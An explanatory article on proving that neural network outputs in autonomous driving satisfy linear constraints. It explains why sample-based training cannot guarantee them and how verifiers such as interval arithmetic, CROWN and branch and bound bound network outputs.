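# Formal guarantees on neural network outputs in autonomous driving

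## What a guarantee on a network's output says

A formal guarantee on a neural network's output is a mathematical proof that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. In a car, the output may be an acceleration, a steering angle or a planned path, and the condition may be that the acceleration stays within a range that avoids a rear-end collision. Engineers want such proofs because a network learns its behaviour from data, so there is no line of code capping the acceleration that they could check. A road test only shows what the network did with the inputs it received during that test.

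The conditions of interest here are linear, meaning that each one compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a number. This class is narrow, but it includes upper and lower limits on a command and straight boundaries on a path.

### Where networks sit in a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory for the car, and control converts it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A neural network can do any of these jobs while ordinary code does the rest.

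An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration. In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, Brosowsky wrote that developers still typically preferred modular systems because a single network is so hard to interpret. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the shift to end-to-end designs to 2024 and 2025, starting with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. The term is loose, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, apply it to any system that learns its parts for the sake of the final driving output. They find that most research systems now output a trajectory, a short series of future positions that a separate controller can follow.

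### The network as a function

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that scale and shift the signals passing through it. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, the input, and returns a list of numbers y = f(x), the output.

Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the results. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that step is max(0, z), so a negative sum becomes zero and a positive one passes unchanged. A toy controller shows the consequence. Let x be the gap to the car ahead in metres, let y be an acceleration in m/s², and let the network have two ReLU units:

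f(x) = −4 + 0.1 · max(0, x − 10) − 0.1 · max(0, x − 70)

Below 10 metres, both units are off and the car brakes at 4 m/s². Between 10 and 70 metres, the first unit is on and the acceleration rises linearly to +2 m/s². Beyond 70 metres, both units are on, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at +2 m/s². The function has three straight pieces, which meet where a unit switches on.

With more inputs, the pieces become polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. Inside one polytope, every unit is either on throughout or off throughout, so the max operations drop out and f is affine: f(x) = Mx + c, where the matrix M and vector c are specific to that polytope. If f is affine on a bounded polytope, a linear condition on its output holds everywhere in the polytope if it holds at the corners, so checking a finite list of points covers infinitely many inputs. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher,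 2025), a paper on training networks to obey constraints in chosen regions, uses this fact.

The difficulty is the number of polytopes, or regions, into which a ReLU network divides its input space. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with two inputs and four hidden units that already divides the plane into thirteen regions. The count grows exponentially with the size of the network and the number of inputs, and for most networks nobody can compute all the regions. However, Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost any choice of weights in a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, regardless of the network's width or depth. Because the total number of regions is still so large, verifiers, the programs that compute proofs, try to handle many regions at once instead of listing them.

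### Linear output constraints

A linear output constraint is a condition A y ≤ b, where A is a matrix, b is a vector, and the inequality has to hold in every row. (An equality, A y = b, also counts.) For an acceleration band from −4 to 2 m/s² the output is a single number and two rows are enough:

A = [1; −1], b = [2; 4], which means y ≤ 2 and −y ≤ 4.

Keeping a planned path inside a lane takes more rows. Suppose a planner outputs sixteen numbers for eight waypoints, giving each waypoint's distance along the lane and its sideways offset w from the lane's centre. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. Each waypoint must therefore satisfy w ≤ 0.8 and −w ≤ 0.8, so A has sixteen rows, each with a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

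Both constraints use the same A and b for every input, but real limits tend to vary with the input. The highest safe acceleration depends on the gap, both cars' speeds and assumptions about how hard each car can brake, so b becomes b(x). If the planner works in map coordinates, the direction of the lane boundary changes along the road, so A becomes A(x). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, and one of its benchmarks concerns a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The network's command must stay within a margin of a linear function of its inputs, which include the aircraft's position and heading, so the upper and lower limits on the command shift as the aircraft drifts from the centre line. The contest's older file format could not express constraints that relate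 outputs to inputs, so the benchmark's designers had to add connections that copy the input into the output.

Limits that vary with the input also make proofs harder. The corner check still works if b varies linearly and A is fixed. If A also varies, A(x) f(x) is a product of two changing quantities, and the worst case may lie inside a region instead of at a corner.

Some ordinary driving rules fall outside the class. To stay out of the rectangle that a parked truck occupies, a car must pass left of it, pass right of it, or stop short, and no single A and b can express that choice. If a planner chooses the side first, the rule becomes linear again.

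Such constraints suit planning and control because the outputs are few and have physical units. Guan and colleagues note that software can check waypoints and trajectories against the drivable area, collisions and comfort limits, but they call direct steering and throttle commands difficult to constrain. Keeping a steering angle within a range is a simple linear constraint, but the range is hard to choose because the same command has different consequences at different speeds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its model generates. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is itself AI-based. A learned checker may catch many bad trajectories, but its approval doesn't prove that a trajectory is safe.

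Constraints can also help in prediction. Brosowsky uses them to keep two forecasts for a neighbouring car separate, one in which it cuts in and one in which it passes. Perception is harder because, although "the stop-sign score exceeds every other score" is a list of linear inequalities, nobody can write down the set of all images that show a stop sign.

### The guarantee, and claims that resemble it

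Let X be the input region, the set of inputs over which the guarantee is to hold. The guarantee is then

for every x in X: A(x) f(x) ≤ b(x).

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), a paper on networks with built-in constraints, states the guarantee in this form. Verifiers usually work with the equivalent negative statement, that no x in X violates any row. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard language for posing such problems, and a typical query in it describes a violation. An input that fits the description is a counterexample that disproves the guarantee, while a proof that no such input exists establishes it.

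The guarantee is true for the toy controller when the band is −4 to 2 and X is all gaps from 0 to 150 metres. If retraining changes one weight so that the second unit's slope goes from −0.1 to −0.09, the slopes no longer cancel beyond 70 metres, and at 150 metres the car accelerates at 2.8 m/s². This altered network helps distinguish four claims that people often confuse. In the table, θ stands for the weights.

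| Claim | In symbols | For the altered toy controller |
|---|---|---|
| No violation on a test set | A f(xᵢ) ≤ b for i = 1, …, N | True, if no recorded gap exceeds 70 m |
| Low probability of violation | P(A f(x) ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from a distribution D | True for ε = 0.001, if at most one gap in a thousand exceeds 70 m |
| No violation in a region, for these weights | A f(x) ≤ b for every x in X | True for gaps of 0–70 m, false for 0–150 m |
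| No violation for any input or any weights | A f_θ(x) ≤ b for every x and every θ | False, until a final step clips the output to the band |

A clean test record shows only that a network met its requirements on the recordings tested. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which concerns networks that predict settings for power grids, reports violations on test sets and then proven worst cases, because samples may miss the rare inputs where violations are most severe. For some constraints on conventionally trained networks, the proven bounds were too loose for verification to be practical. In such cases, only the test results are available, and they still cover only the inputs tested.

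A proof can also bound the probability that a network violates its constraints. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the outputs satisfy their constraints, given a distribution of inputs. The guarantee is reliable only if that distribution matches the inputs the network receives in use. If the toy controller moves from city streets to a motorway, gaps above 70 metres become common and the old ε no longer applies. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that engineers find it hard to combine probabilistic guarantees when they reason about a larger system that mixes learned parts with conventional software.

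A proof over a region of inputs covers rare inputs as fully as common ones, because it doesn't depend on how often each occurs. It applies only to one particular set of weights, so a developer who retrains a network has to prove the property again. The toy controller lost its guarantee when a single weight changed by 0.01.

In *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) design a network that receives a description s of the allowed set C(s) as an extra input. They require the output f_θ(x, s) to lie in C(s) for all weights θ, descriptions s and inputs x. The proof depends only on the form of the last layer, so the guarantee needs no verification after training. However, the designer must know the constraint, or at least its general shape, before building the network.

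Verifiers prove properties of networks with fixed weights. A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it accepts. Soundness alone isn't enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness more loosely, requiring only that a verifier answer "true" whenever the property is true. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports "true" if it finds none is complete in that sense, but not sound. Soundness matters more for a safety argument, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous controller, while an incomplete one wastes effort.

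A verification method can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. The 2026 contest deducted 150 points for an incorrect answer and awarded 10 for a correct one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems. Some of the 94 may be poorly documented answers rather than false proofs. False proofs could also have gone unnoticed if no rival tool exposed them, because the organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance.

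### What the statement can leave out

X has to be a set that someone can write down. For a car-following controller, it can be a range of gaps and a range of speeds. For a camera, it is much harder to define, because developers describe the conditions a system is meant for, such as certain road types and weather, as its operational design domain, and nobody can turn "motorways in light rain" into inequalities on pixels. Proofs about images therefore often start from one image and let every pixel change by a small amount. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls this kind of property the most widely studied. One benchmark in the contest applies it to traffic-sign recognition, with three networks, three images for each and five sizes of change. Proofs of all 45 resulting statements would cover only small changes to at most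 nine images.

The constraint terms A and b come from outside the network. Brosowsky and colleagues allow the source to be a human expert, a rule-based model or a second neural network, and any mistake in the source carries over into the guarantee. If the software computes b(x) from a radar reading that overstates the gap by ten metres, the network can satisfy its constraint while the car follows too closely. A constraint may also be too weak for its purpose. In a bend, for example, the path between two waypoints may leave the lane even if both waypoints are inside it. A useless network, such as one that never lets the car move off, can also satisfy a good constraint. Min and Azizan give the example of an output that must stay below 1, which a network can achieve by always returning the same smaller number.

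Working out what a limit on a command means for safety on the road requires a model of the car, including its braking power, delays and tyre grip. Such a model can be used to define the safe set, the set of commands that preserve safety in the current state. The model must also cover behaviour over time, because a driving network works in a closed loop, where its outputs move the car and so change its later inputs. Guan and colleagues describe how a network that deviates slightly from its training examples can reach states that were rare in training, where its errors compound. A proof over X has a similar problem, because even if every command stays within the band, the car can gradually reach a state outside X, where the proof no longer applies. A safety argument therefore also needs a proof that the car stays in X.

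Even a closed-loop proof applies only to a model of the physical system. In another benchmark from the contest, verifiers must certify that a controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable, but a small ReLU network, which the designers trained to approximate the equations of flight, represents the drone. A successful proof would show only that the controller keeps this approximation stable.

A guarantee proved for the function f over real numbers may not hold for the code that runs in the car, because computers round. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in single-precision arithmetic. The order of additions also matters, and parallel hardware may change it from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the machine and then behave differently, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack.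 The attack requires a malicious designer. In a network designed without malice, the discrepancies are usually tiny and matter mainly when an output is very close to its limit.

The field has begun to state explicitly when a proof assumes exact arithmetic. Under VNN-LIB 2.0, a verifier may ignore rounding only if the query is marked as real-valued. The contest now puts a counterexample in a separate category if its computed output meets the conditions for a violation only to within a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. For a driving controller, the practical answer is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the one required. A proof that the acceleration never exceeds 1.99 m/s² supports a limit of 2 m/s² in the deployed program, provided that someone has also shown the rounding error to be below 0.01 m/s².

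## Why training on sampled inputs cannot give the guarantee

Developers usually teach a network to respect a limit by penalising violations during training. The limit is then a soft constraint, which the trained network may still violate. The input region X usually contains infinitely many inputs, but training runs the network on finitely many. Two networks with the same outputs at those inputs receive the same penalty, even if their outputs differ everywhere else in X.

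### Penalties, logic, attacks and rewards

For a constraint A y ≤ b and training inputs x₁, …, x_N with recorded correct outputs y₁, …, y_N, the simplest penalty method minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ max(0, (A f(xᵢ) − b)ⱼ) ].

The first term measures prediction error. The second adds up how far the output exceeds the limit in each row of the constraint, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Gradient descent lowers the total through repeated small changes to the weights. Once the output at a sample is safely inside the limits, the penalty there and its gradient are both zero, so that penalty no longer influences the weights.

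A penalty can fail even at the sampled inputs, because training trades it off against prediction error. *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. Its toy road had two lanes, ten possible car positions and an obstacle, and the training data included some bad turns. A network trained without a penalty gave a probability of about 0.1 to turning left from the left lane, into the kerb. With a penalty, the probability fell to 0.009. A larger penalty weight λ would have reduced it further, but no λ could have made it zero, because the network's last layer gives every action a positive probability. Gaps between samples did not cause this failure, since there were only ten inputs.

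Ghosh and colleagues also trained steering networks on data from TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with rules for steering back when the car nears the edge of the track. Giving the rules more weight reduced dangerous steering, but too much weight made training worse. If no example in the data met a rule's condition, their method counted the rule as satisfied.

Many driving rules combine conditions with "and", "or" and "if". A differentiable logic translates such a rule into a number that measures how badly an output breaks it, so that gradient descent can reduce the violation. In DL2, a logic from 2019, "t ≤ t′" becomes max(0, t − t′), "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product, which is zero if either part holds. A linear output constraint is an "and" of its rows, so DL2 reproduces the penalty above. Gödel logic instead gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and takes the minimum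 for "and". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls such translation the weakest form of property-based training. Training on computed bounds gives stronger guarantees, but for fewer kinds of property.

Adversarial training replaces the penalty at xᵢ with the largest penalty anywhere in a neighbourhood of xᵢ. The neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs, and an exact maximum of zero would prove the constraint for all of them. But training only estimates the maximum, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a point in the neighbourhood and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the penalty, returning to the neighbourhood whenever it leaves. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to boxes defined by ranges of physical quantities such as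 speed and pitch angle, which suit controllers better than small changes to a recorded input. Its drone controller experiment used 50 steps and 80 random restarts, so each search examined roughly 4,000 points. The true maximum is at least as large as the largest penalty found, but the search gives no upper limit on it.

In reinforcement learning, the samples are the states that a simulated car reaches while it drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains driving networks with a simple reward that covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and with a more complex one that adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Training maximises the average reward, so even a severe penalty has little effect if the event is rare. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points and a driving style causes one crash in a million trips. The expected penalty is 0.001 points per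 trip, so training favours that style if arriving sooner gains more than 0.001 points per trip.

### A violation between the samples

A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to show the gap in the argument from samples to regions. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, let the constraint be f(x) ≤ 1, and let

f(x) = 0.5 + 100 [ relu(x − 0.44) − 2 relu(x − 0.45) + relu(x − 0.46) ],

where relu(z) = max(0, z). Suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the correct output is 0.5 at each.

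Up to 0.44, all three units are off and f is 0.5. The first unit then switches on, and at 0.45 it contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1, so f(0.45) = 1.5. The second unit brings the output back down, and from 0.46 onwards the three contributions cancel, returning f to 0.5. At all eleven samples, the prediction error and the penalty are zero, and so are their gradients. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights unchanged, although the network violates its limit for every x between 0.445 and 0.455. Raising λ has no effect because it multiplies a penalty of zero. Adding 0.45 to the training set would expose this bump, but a similar bump fits between any two neighbouring samples.

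Adversarial search can't give the guarantee either, because it can miss the bump. The function is flat around each sample, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. A random starting point in X lands on the bump with probability 0.02, so 80 random starts all miss it about 20% of the time. With ten input variables and a bump 0.02 wide in each, the bump fills about 10⁻¹⁷ of the region, and random starts would almost never find it.

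A bump built by hand proves that the inference is invalid, and measurements show that trained networks often have such bumps too. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a function of one variable. Its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times its average error of 0.0028.

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) reports a search for constraint violations. One network predicted five household expenses, whose sum had to stay below the household's income, while spending on going out had to stay below 5% of income. Both constraints are linear in the outputs, with limits that depend on the input. After penalty training, 93.5% of predictions satisfied them, but for 97% of the records a verifier found a violation by changing each input by at most a tenth of its range. In a loan-approval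 task, every tested prediction obeyed the rule, but about 0.2% of the records still had a violation nearby.

The result also depends heavily on how thoroughly the tester searches for failures. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The correct digit had to keep the highest score when each pixel changed by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using adversarial search, they trained one group with Gödel logic and another with their own quantitative linear logic (QLL), then checked the trained networks in several ways.

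| Check on the trained networks | Gödel logic | QLL |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes that satisfied the constraint | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Images that withstood an attack using the training logic | 94.7% | 67.7% |
| Images that withstood an attack using QLL | 0.3% | 67.8% |
| Images for which a verifier proved the constraint | 0% | 46.0% |
| Images the verifier could not decide in 30 seconds | 0.4% | 30.0% |

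On random changes the two groups look almost identical, but the verifier found real counterexamples for the Gödel networks on nearly every image it checked. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is the gradient in Gödel logic, which vanishes once the constraint holds. The search during training therefore had little to guide it towards nearby violations, and the networks learned to withstand only a weak attack. The QLL figures varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on the share proved.

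### What samples can prove

Samples can prove a constraint over a whole region if something else limits how fast the output changes between them. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. For one row of the constraint, write g(x) = a·f(x) − b, so that the row holds when g(x) ≤ 0. Suppose that g changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, that every x in X lies within a distance ε of some sample, and that g ≤ −γ at every sample, where γ is a safety margin. Then for every x in X

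g(x) ≤ −γ + Lε,

and the constraint holds throughout X if Lε ≤ γ. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses this argument for a learned function whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones.

The toy controller of the previous section, whose acceleration rises from −4 to +2 m/s² as the gap grows, is simple enough to verify by sampling. Its output changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre of gap. To prove that the acceleration never exceeds 2.1 m/s² for gaps of 0 to 150 metres, an engineer can check every second metre, from 0 to 150. The output at each checked gap is at most 2 m/s², and every other gap is within one metre of a checked one, so the output there can be at most 0.1 m/s² higher. These 76 evaluations therefore prove the limit. The method cannot prove a limit of exactly 2 m/s², because the controller reaches that value and leaves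 no margin.

The bump function satisfies the conditions only with a much finer grid. Its slope reaches 100 and its margin at the samples is 0.5, so every input has to be within 0.005 of a sample. With the eleven training inputs, an input can be as far as 0.05 from the nearest sample, ten times the limit. Those samples also give no usable estimate of the slope, because their outputs are all equal and would imply a slope of zero. A reliable bound L on the slope has to come from the weights or from other knowledge about the function. For deep networks, quick methods of computing L from the weights tend to give values far above the true maximum slope, which requires an even finer grid.

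The larger obstacle is the number of inputs. On a region with sides of length 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 needs about 10 points for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰ for ten. Halving the spacing multiplies the last figure by about 1,000. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) notes that the count grows like (r/ε)^d for a region of diameter r with d inputs and spacing ε. The paper samples only the part of the state space that matters for the demonstrated behaviour, which reduces the work but shrinks the region that the proof covers. Restricting the region in this way is not enough for camera images. A small greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels has 12,544 inputs, and trying just two values for each pixel would take more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ images. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) cites this exponential growth as a reason to avoid sampling when forcing a network to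 be affine on a region.

Choosing the samples more cleverly doesn't remove the growth in general. Berner and colleagues study methods that reconstruct an unknown ReLU network to a fixed accuracy at every input, using only its outputs at chosen points. They prove that the number of points needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of input variables, even if the method picks each point after seeing the earlier outputs. For networks with 15 input variables, seven layers and weights of up to 2, an accuracy of 1/1024 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. The theorem concerns reconstruction, which is harder than checking one constraint, and it assumes no further knowledge of the function. It doesn't apply to a verifier, which uses the network's weights as well as its outputs.

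Random samples can support a different kind of claim, about how often violations occur. Let p be the probability that an input drawn from some distribution violates the constraint. The chance that N independent draws are all clean is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After N samples without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below about 3/N. A thousand such samples give a bound of about 0.3%. The same arithmetic determines how far a car would have to drive to demonstrate a low crash rate.

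The rule has conditions that are easy to break. The tester must draw the samples after training ends, because training fits the weights to the training samples. The draws must also be independent, which successive video frames from one drive are not. Like any probabilistic guarantee, the bound depends on the distribution sampled. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bump function violates its limit 1% of the time, and about 300 random draws would find a violation with 95% probability. If inputs are spread evenly between 0.44 and 0.46, the function violates its limit 50% of the time.

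### The LEGO-road experiment

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) at Maynooth University in Ireland trained a network on sampled images for a small driving task, then tried to verify it formally. They built a track from LEGO road plates, placed a small robot car at various points on it, and took 385 images with the car's camera. They labelled each image with the coordinates of the centre of the path ahead, which the robot's software uses to calculate how to drive the motors. To make proofs easier, they reduced the images to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels and used a network with only about 234,000 parameters.

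The property was local robustness, which means that if no pixel of an image x₀ changes by more than ε, neither predicted coordinate may move by more than δ. For a fixed image, this is a linear output constraint with four rows, an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate. The team trained the network twice, for 100 passes through the data each time. The first run used the images alone. The second added a loss term from Gödel logic, used PGD to find the worst nearby image, and balanced the two loss terms automatically.

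Bukhari and colleagues report that, in tests on samples, the logical constraint improved predictions for adversarial images and greatly increased the share of predictions that satisfied it.

The proofs did not follow. The team found α,β-CROWN unsuitable for a network that predicts coordinates instead of classes, at least without modification. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown", two did not support some of the network's operations, and one stopped with an error. A fifth tool, NNV, computed bounds on the output for one example image:

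| Change allowed per pixel (normalised image) | Network trained on images alone | Network trained with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | x from 9 to 107, y from 19 to 97 | x from 8 to 107, y from 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | x and y from 1 to 112 | x and y from 1 to 112 |

If the normalised pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, far too small for a person to notice. Yet even for changes this small, the bounds for the constrained network allow the predicted centre of the path to be almost anywhere across the image, and they are slightly wider than those for the ordinary network. At 0.01, the bounds for both networks cover the whole image, so they don't usefully limit either network's prediction.

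The wide bounds alone don't show that the network is sensitive to small changes, although Bukhari and colleagues interpret them that way. NNV computes a range that is meant to contain every possible output, and this range can be much wider than the true range because approximations accumulate from layer to layer. The true outputs might move by one pixel or by fifty. Showing a violation would require an altered image whose prediction moves by more than δ. The experiment therefore failed to prove robustness but didn't disprove it, whereas in the digit experiment the verifier found counterexamples. It also suggests that fewer violations on samples need not mean tighter bounds, although a comparison on one image is weak evidence.

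### What sampling does well

Sampling-based training is popular partly because it needs only the ability to run the network and compute gradients, so it works for networks of any size and for almost any rule that can be expressed as a number. It is also fast. For the household expenses, Goyal and colleagues trained with a penalty in under four minutes, while their method that guarantees the constraint took about 28 hours. Across their tasks, guaranteeing the constraint made training 10 to 500 times slower.

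Training with logical constraints often reduces violations sharply. In an experiment by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, a gliding drone had to keep its control output between 0.184 and 0.19 when it was near its intended path at a suitable pitch angle. After ordinary training, 23% of random inputs from that region satisfied the limits, and none of the inputs found by adversarial search did. After training with logical constraints, all the random inputs satisfied them, as did 83% to 95% of the adversarial ones, depending on the logic, but the prediction error was about three times as large. The other 5% to 17% of adversarial inputs were known violations, so these controllers would have failed verification.

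The approach can also be applied to perception networks that are too large for most verifiers. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) found that leading models for recognising road events often broke stated logical requirements. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applied logic-based losses to a larger driving dataset and reported a lower risk of such violations without extra labelling. Enforcing the long list of rules made training about 2.75 times slower.

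The largest gains come from simulating far more driving than any set of recordings could contain. In self-play, many copies of one driving network share a simulated road and learn from their encounters. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network trained to imitate recorded driving fails behind a braking car because the moments before a stop are rare in the recordings. A self-play version slows down and plans a safe path around the stopped car. Gigaflow, a self-play system that trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

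Such a record still depends on the traffic in the simulator. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with other software that did not reach the same performance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested networks both against copies of themselves and against cars controlled by a standard car-following formula. Even 100 billion steps of self-play did not close the gap between the two kinds of traffic. The paper credits Gigaflow with narrowing the gap by varying the reward during training, which exposes the network to more driving styles.

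Training on sampled inputs can also make a later proof possible. In another test by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, on images of clothing, the score for the correct class had to stay above a fixed threshold when pixels changed slightly. The verifier could not prove this for any image with ordinarily trained networks, but with networks trained using QLL it proved it for 99% of the images it checked. The networks were deliberately tiny, with 4 and 8 channels in their two convolutional layers. Across all the experiments, training took less than four days of computing, and verification took almost nine.

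## Proving a property of a trained network

To prove one row of a linear output constraint, a verifier uses the function g(x) = a·f(x) − b from the previous section, which is at most zero wherever the row holds. Since g is a weighted sum of the outputs minus a constant, the verifier can attach it to the network as a final layer. It then has to show that the largest value of g over the input region X is at most zero.

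Computing that maximum exactly often takes too long, so most verifiers bound it from below and above. Running the network on a single input in X gives a lower bound, and if that value is positive, the input is a counterexample. A separate calculation gives an upper bound U on g over all of X, and if U ≤ 0, the row is proved. If U is positive and no counterexample has been found, the verifier must do more computation or return "unknown".

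A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to compare the methods:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x from −1 to 1.

This network computes the absolute value of x, so its largest output is 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, which is true.

### Interval arithmetic

The bound that takes the least computation comes from passing ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the top of each input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. For the lower limit, it does the opposite. A ReLU unit turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

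In the example, x and −x both range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU output ranges from 0 to 1 and their sum from 0 to 2. The bound of 2 is above 1.5, so the method fails to prove the property. It cannot rule out an output of 2, which would require x to be both 1 and −1, because it treats the two ranges as independent.

This failure does not show that the property is false. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 1.5, interval arithmetic would again give a bound of 2 and fail, but this time the property would be false, because x = 1 gives y = 1. Only an input that breaks the limit can show that a property is false.

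### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the verifier already knows that the value z entering a unit lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. Such units are stable, and the verifier can treat them exactly. An unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, has a bend in its graph, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

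αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. The verifier adds these inequalities, which cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This proves the property, and 1 is the smallest possible upper bound because the network's output reaches 1.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to deep networks by working backwards from the output. It starts by writing g as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each unstable unit by its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative, which leaves a linear function of the layer before. Repeating this down to the input gives g(x) ≤ c·x + d. On a box with centre m and half-widths r, the right-hand side is at most c·m + Σ|cᵢ|rᵢ + d. Shen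 and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, contrast this with forward methods, which accumulate error because they relax each layer independently. The backward pass takes the later layers into account, and they report that its bounds are often much tighter for a moderate amount of extra computation.

Later versions refine the choice of lines. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN searches for the values that make the bound tightest. A poor search costs tightness but never soundness. The function with a hidden bump from the previous section shows the effect:

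f(x) = 0.5 + 100 [ relu(x − 0.44) − 2 relu(x − 0.45) + relu(x − 0.46) ].

The network's true maximum output for inputs between 0 and 1 is 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 110.5. CROWN gives 90.5 with α = 1 for the middle unit, and 50 with the best choice, α = 0.55. All three bounds are correct, but none is close enough to be useful. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS refine the method further by adding cutting planes, inequalities that exclude some combinations of unit values that the separate pairs of lines bounding each unit allow.

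### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the first example, splitting at x = 0 makes even interval arithmetic exact. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second ranges from 0 to 1, and when x is between 0 and 1, the reverse is true. In both halves y ≤ 1, so the property holds.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier keeps a list of parts, computes a bound for each, drops those it has proved, and splits the others again. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds a counterexample. It can split a part by halving the range of one input or by separating the cases where a unit is on and where it is off.

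Splitting on whether each of the bump function's three units is on or off divides the interval at 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46. Only four of the eight on-off combinations can occur, one for each piece of the interval. The function is linear on each piece, with maxima of 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Therefore f ≤ 2 holds on the whole interval, while f ≤ 1 fails at x = 0.45.

Splitting a unit adds a constraint that plain bound propagation ignores. If the first unit is off, x must be at most 0.44, but CROWN still maximises over the whole interval. β-CROWN accounts for the constraint by adding β(0.44 − x) to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. This term is never negative where the unit is off, so the bound stays valid there. For example, if the original bound is x, setting β = 1 lowers its maximum from 1 to 0.44.

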